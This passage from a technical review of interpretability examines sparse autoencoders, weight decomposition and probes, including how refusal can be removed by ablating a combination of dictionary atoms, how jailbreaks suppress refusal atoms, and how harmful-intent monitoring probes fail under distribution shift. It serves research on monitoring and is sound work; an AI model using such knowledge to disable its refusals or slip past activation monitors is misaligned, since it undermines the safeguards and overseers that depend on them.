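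- networks whose weight matrices they had replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, with or without the learned token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input)
- a control, which was the trained network with a fresh random vector at every token, so that two occurrences of "cat" had nothing in common

For each dictionary, they sampled 100 atoms and had a language model describe each one. They then gave the model passages with highlighted tokens, and it used the description to judge which of those tokens activated the atom. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

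In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks. A high average description score therefore can't show that a dictionary has found learned features.

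The trained and random networks had different kinds of atoms, however, which the averages did not show. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. An atom active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight has 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, atoms were active on only one or a few tokens at every layer. Such atoms are easy to describe, which helps explain their good scores.

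Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because it was also consistently high in the control, where the input vectors carried no information about the tokens. But it showed a difference between trained and random networks that the standard scores did not.

### What random weights leave intact

Heap and colleagues also suggest that sparse autoencoders may be working properly when fitted to random networks. A linear map preserves sparse codes even if its matrix is random, and a random network does something similar, with some distortion from its nonlinear parts. A dictionary fitted to the network may therefore correctly describe what it does, which is to pass on the sparse structure of its input. If so, the mistake is to treat the dictionary's atoms as evidence of learning.

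Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data, sparse features and Gaussian noise, through a small random network. Beforehand, the sparse data were much easier than the noise to describe with few atoms. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller because the noise had also become easier to describe sparsely. Word vectors, too, became easier to describe after passing through a random network. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the architecture rather than from the texts or anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each explanation contributes in language models.

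Two other experiments separated trained and random networks more clearly. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The dictionary fitted to the shuffled model had many atoms for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them sensibly. This fits the low scores that Heap and colleagues found for their smallest random models. The choice of layer may also matter. Bricken and colleagues used MLP neurons, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward by addition even when every later layer is random.

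The other experiment, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used small language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and probes can read the position of the pieces from its activations. Researchers can therefore look for 768 known properties, such as "there is a knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each property, Karvonen and colleagues found the atom that detected it best, then averaged the detection scores.

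In their discussion of the study, Heap and colleagues report that dictionaries for the trained chess model captured considerably more of this structure than those for a random one. They suggest that language differs from chess because concepts in language are already sparse, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Another likely reason for the difference is that a network has to compute the position from the moves. The token "Nf3" shows that a knight has just moved to f3, but whether it is still there twenty moves later depends on every move since. A random network can pass on the tokens it receives, but it is unlikely to keep track of the board. Properties that no single token reveals are therefore a better test of learned computation than an average over a dictionary's atoms.

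### Dictionaries with random parts

Another test keeps the trained network and randomises part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the atoms are fixed random directions. In the second, training can move the atoms, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, training can move the atoms freely, but the encoder's directions are random and fixed, so the only part of the encoder that training can adjust is the threshold at which each atom becomes active.

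Besides reconstruction and description scores, they used two tests of whether individual atoms are useful. One trains a classifier on the single best atom for a concept, such as a text's language. The other edits facts. It takes the activation for "Paris", replaces some of its coefficients with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The results for a BatchTopK autoencoder with about 160 active atoms, fitted to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, were:

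| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy with one atom | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of the atoms that stayed near random directions were also almost as accurate as those of fully trained atoms (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted dictionaries match trained ones and that passing the standard tests doesn't establish that a decomposition is meaningful.

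The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. No single restricted version matched the trained dictionary on every measure. In 30 comparisons across two models and several layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on the one-atom classifier and in 20 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

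The most successful restricted version is also less random than it sounds. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Training is free to choose u, so the atom can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which is correct, but the tests may not require an exact match. The encoder was also free to learn when each atom should be active, and descriptions depend on exactly that. When the researchers fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the atoms had description scores above 0.7.

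Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a true feature, lowered the variance explained to 0.691 but the editing score only to 0.681. An atom can therefore point mostly in a random direction and still contribute to a successful edit. The editing test makes this easier because the atoms to swap are learned from a pool of 73,728, which is likely to contain some combination that works.

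Some evidence suggests that ordinary training also stays near its random start. After 5% of its training, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its atoms had barely moved. This agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that reconstruction settles long before the atoms do. Staying near the random start would help explain why a new seed gives different atoms.

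### Removing an atom or adding it

Determining whether the later layers use a particular atom requires an intervention, because none of these comparisons settles it. The intervention can be ablation, which removes the atom's contribution, or steering, which adds more of it.

Bricken and colleagues used both on their one-layer model. They set an atom's coefficient to zero throughout a passage and recorded how the prediction of each token changed. They also fixed the coefficient at a high value and generated text from the model, and the resulting text matched the atom's interpretation. These results were independent evidence about the model because the fit had not used the later layers.

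One of their atoms was active on DNA sequences and also on the characters that introduce them, such as the mark after 5 in "5'-TCT". Removing the atom at those characters made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed, so the activity was useful to the network, even though it looks like an error on a list of activating tokens.

As in the squaring layer, a positive result shows only that the atom overlaps with something the network uses on the inputs tested, and the overlap can be loose. Suppose the output depends on an activation only through its projection onto a unit vector v, and the atom d has a cosine similarity of ρ with v. Steering by αd changes the projection by αρ. If ρ = 0.7, steering along the atom changes the projection 70% as much as steering along v. Multiplying α by 1.43 makes up the difference, and the two then produce the same output.

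Ablation is more demanding. Removing the direction d from an activation cv gives

x′ = cv − cρd,

whose projection onto v is c(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.7, about half of the original projection remains. But behaviour often changes at a threshold, and then half may be enough. Galichin and colleagues' experiment on refusal is a real case. Their combination of 64 atoms had a similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so by this formula, removing it would leave 74% of the projection. Yet it stopped refusals as effectively as removing the true direction did. If a model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 3.5, and a harmful request gives 4, then lowering it to 2.96 is enough. The combination might also contain other directions that matter for refusal, which this calculation ignores.

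An imprecise atom can do damage that a test of the intended behaviour won't detect. The part of d perpendicular to v has no effect on this output, but another circuit may use it on other inputs. Researchers can look for such damage by measuring unrelated behaviour, comparing the atom with nearby and random directions of the same length, and finding the smallest change that produces the intended behaviour. Another sign, mentioned by Bricken and colleagues, is that an atom at a slight angle to the true feature may match its description when strongly active but behave inconsistently when its coefficient is small.

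They also show that the conclusion depends on how an atom's effect is measured. Two atoms from different networks both responded to abbreviated journal names in citations. The atoms were active on almost the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, and both raised the probability of the full stop that follows. But their effects across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated, because the effects on tokens that were never likely to come next were essentially noise. Someone who compared the full lists of effects would wrongly conclude that the two atoms had different functions.

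A negative result is ambiguous too. Suppose a network refuses when either of two variables, a or b, is above 1, and on a harmful request both equal 2. The network still refuses if we remove either one, although it uses both. A researcher who removed the corresponding atoms only one at a time on this request would wrongly discard both features.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which places causal questions on a ladder of three rungs. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. For refusal, the rungs are:

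| Rung | Question | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A probe's accuracy or an atom's activity | One can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Ablation or steering over a set of prompts | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
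| Counterfactual | Would this jailbroken prompt have led to refusal if the activation had been different? | The same run with one thing changed and the rest held fixed | The change would have caused refusal in this run |

Fitting a dictionary gives only correlational evidence, and so does a description that predicts where an atom is active, however accurate it is. A probe could predict refusal perfectly even if the network never uses the probe's direction, because an earlier variable could cause both the activation pattern and the refusal.

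Intervention rules out that explanation but supports only a limited claim. Steering a model towards refusal with a direction shows that the direction can control refusal. It doesn't show that the model uses this direction as its own refusal variable, that no other direction would work, or that the result extends to new jailbreaks. Similarly, changing the output by replacing part of a network's activations shows that the replacement is sufficient to change the output, but not whether the original part was necessary.

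An average effect may also hide changes on individual prompts. If an ablation turns 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals in a set of 100 prompts, the refusal rate stays the same even though the ablation changed whether the model refused on 40 of them.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about what the model would do if a specific activation were different, since a researcher can edit that activation and rerun the same prompt with fixed sampling, so that only the edit differs. Claims about concepts are harder to check, for example that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. A researcher would need to know which edit amounts to recognising harm and what should stay the same when it happens. A dictionary is supposed to supply that edit,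 so using the edit to validate the dictionary would be circular.

In a pilot survey of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Many problems came from ordinary verbs. Saying that an atom "encodes" honesty can mean that honesty can be predicted from the atom, or that the network computes with it, and only the first follows from a good description score. Because the survey classified claims partly by such verbs, it measures how papers can be read rather than how many findings are wrong.

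### Fitting dictionaries to computation

Testing every atom after the dictionary is fitted is slow, and it can't repair a dictionary that divided the activations badly. Several methods therefore include the network's computation in the fit.

**End-to-end sparse autoencoders** change the meaning of a good reconstruction. The researcher puts the rebuilt activation Dz back into the network and makes

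difference between g(x) and g(Dz) + λ‖z‖₁

small on average, where g is the rest of the network and the difference is usually the KL divergence between the two output distributions. Errors that don't affect the output then cost nothing.

The end-to-end objective answers the counterexample of the squaring layer, whose ten neurons produce by-products that the next layer doesn't use. At u = 3, the activation is (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), and the next layer uses only its dot product with w = (1, 2, …, 2), which is 9. A single atom along w with a coefficient of 9/√37, about 1.48, gives the right output. This leaves a squared error of about 11.8 in the activation, whose squared length is 14, so training an ordinary autoencoder would never produce this solution. The end-to-end objective favors it because no other atom of length one gives the output 9 with a smaller coefficient.

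The method also helps when the later layers use a curve at a different resolution, because it places more atoms where small errors affect the output. But it doesn't solve the colour-and-shape case, where the combined atoms give the right output and still have the lower penalty. An unused curve in the data is also a problem, because atoms for short segments of the curve give the right output on every text in the corpus.

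A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. It doesn't have to reproduce the hidden neurons, so it leaves out by-products of the layer's internal computation, although it may need several atoms to approximate a curved function such as u². It can ignore distinctions that don't affect the layer's output, but not those that only later layers ignore. Combined atoms for colour and shape remain a problem, because a single "red square" atom can write the layer's responses to both red and square.

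**Jacobian sparse autoencoders** try to simplify the connections between atoms. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, fit one dictionary to the input of an MLP and another to its output. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(coefficient of output atom i) / ∂(coefficient of input atom j),

so a zero means that a small change in input atom j has no effect on output atom i. The training objective adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty on the sum of |Jᵢⱼ|. With about 32,000 atoms in each dictionary, the full table has a billion entries per token. But the TopK encoders leave only 32 atoms active at each end, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries matter, and training takes about twice as long as for one ordinary autoencoder.

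In an earlier example, with the atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the usual penalty was lower for writing (2, 1) as a₁ + √2a₃ than as 2a₁ + a₂. The Jacobian penalty can reverse this. Suppose the layer sends the first coordinate to one output atom and the second to another. With a₁ and a₂, the derivatives are 1 and 1, which add up to 2. With a₁ and a₃, they are 1, 0.71 and 0.71, because a₃ affects both outputs, and they add up to 2.41. The Jacobian penalty is therefore lower for a₁ and a₂, which match the layer's computation.

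On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, Farnik and colleagues obtained much sparser Jacobians with only slightly worse reconstruction and about equally good description scores. Because derivatives describe only small changes, the researchers also tested a large one by lowering an input coefficient by 1, when the typical value was 2.5. The derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output coefficient for 97.7% of input-output pairs, so the MLP was mostly linear in the new coordinates.

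They then repeated the fit on networks with random weights. Jacobians were always sparser in the trained networks, by a fairly small margin for ordinary autoencoders and a much larger one for those trained with the penalty. Unlike the description scores, this measure distinguishes learned computation from a random network. It covers only one MLP at a time, so a sparse connection between two atoms doesn't show that later layers use the second atom.

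The penalty also fails on colour and shape. Suppose the layer turns "red" into "warm" and "square" into "cornered". A red square involves two derivatives of 1 if the atoms are separate at both ends, but only one if they are combined into "red square" and "warm and cornered", so the penalty favours the combined atoms. This happens because the penalty counts connections for one input at a time. For ten colours and ten shapes, separate atoms need 20 connections in total and combined atoms need 100, but each input uses only two of the 20 or one of the 100.

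### Decomposing the weights

A more radical approach decomposes the weights instead of the activations. An early version required too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for realistic use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable version that was better at finding known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

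Their method, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

with a small remainder. Each piece reads the activation's projection onto one direction, v, and writes a multiple of another, u. The fit has three main parts:

1. A second neural network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The method partly or fully switches off unimportant pieces, in many combinations, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It chooses some combinations at random and searches for others that do the most damage.
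3. Penalties keep the number of important pieces per token low and discourage pieces that are important on a great many tokens.

The second part makes the method different from the dictionaries above. Switching off all the unimportant pieces together would be easier, but it would allow false decompositions. Suppose two pieces affect the same output, one raising it by 5 and the other lowering it by 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged even though the network uses both, while removing only one changes the output by 5.

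The same requirement rules out a lookup table, in which each text in the corpus has its own invented set of weights that gives the right output for that text, and only that set counts as important there. Such a table would match the network's outputs perfectly without explaining how the network works. It fails the requirement because the output becomes wrong when the method also switches on some of the other sets.

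This also solves the colour-and-shape case. Let r, b, s and c be perpendicular directions for red, blue, square and circle, and suppose the layer responds to them separately:

W = o_r rᵀ + o_b bᵀ + o_s sᵀ + o_c cᵀ.

For a red square, r + s, the pieces for blue and circle contribute nothing, so it doesn't matter whether they are on. If combined pieces replace the separate ones, the piece for red squares, ½(o_r + o_s)(r + s)ᵀ, gives the correct output, o_r + o_s, on its own. But if the piece for red circles is also on, it adds ½(o_r + o_c), and the output is wrong. The method rejects the combined pieces even though they would need only one important piece per object instead of two.

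Segments of a curve fail for the same reason, because pieces for neighbouring segments respond to each other's inputs. In the squaring layer, the weights that lead into the ten neurons form a single piece and so do the weights that lead out, so the by-products never appear as separate parts. The four counterexamples compare as follows, judged by what each method's objective favours:

| Method | Curve the network doesn't use | Curve used at another resolution | Colour and shape | By-products |
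|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end autoencoder | Not solved | Mostly solved | Not solved | Solved |
| Transcoder | Not solved | Partly solved | Not solved | Solved inside the layer |
| Jacobian autoencoder | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Solved inside the layer |
| Weight decomposition | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |

The last row describes a decomposition that fully meets the requirement, but the one Bushnaq and colleagues obtained doesn't. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output. The divergence rose to 3.84 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. Many combinations of these pieces therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in circuits that hardly matter, but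 they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

The results are still encouraging. The model has 24 weight matrices besides its embeddings, and the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 were important at a typical token. Many are easy to interpret. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently, whereas transcoders used nearly all their atoms, however many they had. This is good evidence against feature splitting in weight decomposition, at least for small models.

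The reconstruction results are less impressive. With only the important pieces switched on, prediction loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. This was better than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its usual objective. The clear advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives, although transcoders did well mainly on the objective they had been trained for.

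The pieces also passed some intervention tests. Two of them seemed to make the model attend to recent tokens, and they were spread over several attention heads, the units in which researchers usually look for such behaviour. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. In another test, editing a single piece by hand changed the model's predictions of emoticons.

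### The corpus in computation-aware methods

All these methods still depend on the texts used for fitting. End-to-end autoencoders and transcoders average their errors over a corpus, and Jacobian autoencoders average their derivatives. A concept that rarely occurs adds little to these averages, just as in an ordinary fit. Ablation and steering depend on the choice of prompts in the same way.

Weight decomposition depends less on the corpus, because the pieces and the remainder must add up to the network's actual weights whatever texts are used. But the corpus still determines which pieces count as important. If no text triggers a mechanism, it counts as unimportant throughout the corpus, and the objective doesn't reward separating it from the remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a narrow set of texts to find only the pieces relevant to one topic, which would take less compute.

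Concepts that always occur together remain a problem as well. Take the court opinions in which legal language, r, and Latin, s, always occur in the proportion 3 to 4, and suppose a layer responds to them separately, W = prᵀ + qsᵀ. Every activation is a multiple of 3r + 4s. One can then split the weights into

M = (3p + 4q)(3r + 4s)ᵀ/25 and R = (4p − 3q)(4r − 3s)ᵀ/25.

M and R add up to W. On every court opinion, M gives the whole output and R gives zero, so switching R on or off makes no difference, even in a thorough search for damaging combinations. This split needs only one important piece, while the true split needs two, so the method selects the one that merges the concepts.

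On a text with Latin alone, the correct response is q, but M gives 0.48p + 0.64q. A researcher who had dismissed R as unimportant would expect a response to legal language in a text that contains none. The decomposition still contains the missing part, unlike a dictionary that had merged the two atoms, and repeating the ablation test on the new text would show that R now matters.

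## How dictionaries and probes behave on inputs unlike their fitting data

Researchers fit dictionaries and probes to collected texts, then apply them to whatever a model receives in use. Users write in other languages, paste in whole code repositories and look for wordings that get around a safeguard. Such a difference between the fitting data and later inputs is called a distribution shift. A dictionary can fail under distribution shift even if it matches the network's computation on its fitting data.

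### Four ways to fail

Someone who monitors a model by watching a single atom may miss a concept when it appears in inputs unlike the examples used to choose the atom. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an atom in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B that picked out English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. (The AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the atom, which represented the English words rather than the room, was not active on the French phrase at all. Another atom may cover the French phrase, but someone who chose atoms using English examples wouldn't know which one. A dictionary may also have no atom for the concept. The web-text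 dictionary for Qwen 1.5 had no close match for refusal because harmful requests were rare in the corpus.

The encoder can also give the wrong code for a new combination of concepts, even if every concept has the right atom. Take three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane,

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2),

and fitting data in which a₁ occurs with a₂, and a₂ with a₃, but a₁ never occurs with a₃. Suppose the encoder computes the first coefficient as ReLU(w · x) with w = (1, 1/√3). The dot products of w with the three atoms are 1, 0 and −1, so this coefficient is exactly right on all the fitting data. On a new activation z₁a₁ + z₃a₃, however, the encoder returns ReLU(z₁ − z₃). If z₁ is 0.8 and z₃ is 0.6, it returns 0.2 instead of 0.8. A search for the non-negative code with the fewest active atoms would find both correct values.

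An atom can be active for a different reason than its user assumes. In a dataset of ChatGPT and human texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an atom that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The classifier used only the last token, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. On texts without this difference, the atom would still be active on full stops, but it would no longer be evidence of who wrote them.

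Finally, the atom may respond to the right concept while the link between that concept and the model's behaviour changes. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, have separate sets of atoms for harm and for refusal. Turning down the harm atoms lowered the probability that a reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random atoms. An active harm atom is therefore a good sign that the model will refuse an ordinary harmful request. But jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to prevent refusals, work by suppressing particular refusal atoms. If the harm atoms stay active under a jailbreak, a prediction of refusal based on them will be wrong. Joshi and colleagues connect such cases with the theory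 of transportability, which covers when a causal effect measured under one set of conditions also holds under another.

These failures need different fixes. Fitting the dictionary to more varied text can supply a missing atom, and a better encoder can correct a wrong code. Examples that separate authorship from punctuation would expose the misleading label, and repeating the interventions on jailbreaks would show that the link to refusal had changed. Reconstruction error can give some warning of missing atoms and wrong codes, but it can't reveal a misleading label or a changed link, because the dictionary may still rebuild the activations perfectly. Dorrell's optimality test has the same limitation. A plain probe can't be missing an atom because it doesn't use any, but it too can depend on punctuation or on a link that no longer holds.

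### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. It applies to probes and to single atoms with a threshold, since both are classifiers. Let S be the distribution of the labelled fitting data, T the distribution of deployment inputs, and H a class of classifiers, such as all linear probes at one layer. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the shares of inputs that classifier h gets wrong under each distribution. Then, for every h in H,

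ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where

d(S, T) = 2 × max |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)| over all pairs h₁, h₂ in H,

λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)] over all h in H.

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) In words, the error in deployment is at most the error on the fitting data, plus half the divergence between the two distributions, plus the lowest combined error that any single probe achieves on both. The divergence measures how much the rate of disagreement between two probes can change from one distribution to the other.

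To prove the bound, let h* be the probe with the smallest combined error. On deployment inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, the rate at which h and h* disagree is at most ½d higher on deployment inputs than on the fitting data. On the fitting data, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

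Only λ requires labels from deployment. The first term uses labels for the fitting data, and researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs. A linear classifier trained to distinguish fitting inputs from deployment inputs can give a lower limit on it. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of each, then d is at least 2(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8. Half of that is 0.9, so the bound allows an error of at least 90% and is of no practical use. Web text and chatbot conversations are probably at least this easy to distinguish.

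Estimating the divergence also takes a lot of data. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and probes of VC dimension v (a measure of how flexible they are), the bound has an additional term of

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For linear probes on 4,096 dimensions, v is 4,097, and it takes about two million inputs from each distribution to bring this term below 1.

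The bound covers the worst case, so a probe may do much better than it guarantees. Here it mainly shows what we can't learn from unlabelled traffic. If λ is large, no probe in the class works well on both distributions, and a probe's performance on the fitting data is a poor guide to its performance in deployment. Even if λ is small, a large divergence means that training may select a probe that does poorly in deployment over others that fit the labelled data equally well.

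Labelling some deployment inputs helps with both problems. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted average of the errors on fitting and deployment examples, with weight α on the deployment examples. This average differs from the true deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), which shrinks as α grows. But a few labelled examples give a noisy estimate of the deployment error, so α = 1 is not always best. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, intermediate weights did better than using either source alone.

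### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well different methods handle new combinations of concepts, using artificial activations whose true concepts were known. Each activation mixed a few active concepts in a space with fewer dimensions than there were concepts. The researchers left certain combinations out of the fitting data and used them for the test. For example, the fitting data might combine concept A with B and B with C, and the test would then combine A with C.

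The task is to decide whether the first concept's value is above 0.5. In training, the first concept never occurs without the second, so a classifier can partly rely on the second. This shortcut fails in the test, where the second concept is absent.

They compared four ways to obtain a code, and also trained a linear probe directly on the activations:

- an autoencoder's encoder
- a step-by-step search for each input, using the autoencoder's atoms
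- the same search, using atoms learned by a classical method that alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary
- the same search, using the true atoms

The search with the true atoms classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so superposition doesn't make the task impossible. With up to 500 concepts, the classical method reached 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. The classical method got worse with more concepts, and at 10,000 the average correlation between its coefficients and the true ones was only about 0.3. But its results on familiar and new combinations remained similar, so the problem was probably its atoms rather than the new combinations. The autoencoders' codes had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

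More data didn't solve the problem for autoencoders either, though it helped the classical method. In a test with 100 concepts, ten active at once, the classical method's correlation with the true coefficients rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples. Classifiers trained on autoencoder codes did worse than the linear probe however many examples they had.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute most of this failure to atoms that point in the wrong directions. A search could not make up for these errors, even when it started from the encoder's own code. The encoder can also fail as it does in the 120-degree example, but that wasn't the main problem in these experiments. The classical method isn't a ready replacement either, because at 5,000 concepts the average cosine similarity between its atoms and the true ones was only about 0.25.

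The researchers also compared the methods on activations from two language models. They trained classifiers for eight tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography or the topic of a news story. The dictionaries had 2,048 atoms for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracies were:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from the classical method | 92.38% | 95.79% |
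| Codes from a sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| The activations themselves | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, the classical method beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the plain probe on six. On Pythia, its advantage was about as large as the measurement uncertainty. These results show that searching for each code separately is practical with dictionaries of this size. They don't test new combinations, since the training and test texts came from the same distribution and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. It is still unknown whether dictionaries for language models fail on new combinations, as dictionaries do on artificial data.

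### Dictionary probes and plain probes

Researchers had good reason to hope that dictionaries would make probes more robust. A plain probe can use any direction in the activations, including directions that reflect accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier limited to a few interpretable atoms might have to rely on the concept itself.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on dictionary atoms with standard methods applied to the activations, using 113 classification tasks and mainly Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained the dictionary classifier on the atoms whose average activity differed most between the two classes. With plenty of data, a researcher who picked the method with the best validation score would have chosen the dictionary for 14 of the tasks, and would have done slightly worse overall than a researcher who didn't have the dictionary as an option.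 The dictionary didn't help on average when data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

Eight of the tasks also had a shifted test set of 300 examples. Two used harder versions of standard tests for grammar and logical entailment, and three changed the language of the text. The other three altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression on the activations generally performed better under these shifts than the dictionary probe did.

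To find out why the dictionary probe did badly on three of the tasks, the researchers asked a language model to rank eight atoms by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant atom raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task. The third task, recognising politicians, seemed to need all eight. Removing irrelevant atoms recovered only a little of the loss. The larger problem was that relevant atoms, like the one for the English phrase "living room", did not carry over to the new texts.

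In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in a prompt, whether or not the model refused. The 4,046 training prompts came from a collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count.

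The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks, including harmless prompts that models often wrongly refuse. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this set. No single dictionary atom could fit even the training data. A dictionary probe with about 20 atoms fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted set. Continuing to train the dictionary on conversations closed about half the gap.

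Part of the gap comes from information that the dictionary discards. Smith and colleagues trained plain probes on the dictionary's rebuilt activations and measured how much the AUROC fell compared with probes on the originals:

| Dictionary | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

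The original dictionary's loss was about 27 times as large on the shifted prompts as on familiar data. Testing only on familiar data would have made the missing information seem negligible.

The dictionary did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the atoms that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team then removed this difference and several others from the data, which presumably helped the plain probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues successfully used a simpler method to find such problems: looking at the texts on which a plain probe scores highest.

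In a discussion of the Google DeepMind results, Marks objected that the experiment tests the wrong claim. It tests whether classifiers are more robust when they depend on only a few concepts, so Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the atoms to choose which ones to include. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An atom for the model's concept would then perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, though it might describe the model better.

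One of the researchers replied that the size of the gap still counts against the dictionaries. Either harmful intent is not one of the model's basic concepts, or the dictionaries represent it badly. Marks's objection is right about what a poor sparse probe shows, but it doesn't apply to the rebuilt activations, where the probe could use every direction and information about harm was still missing.

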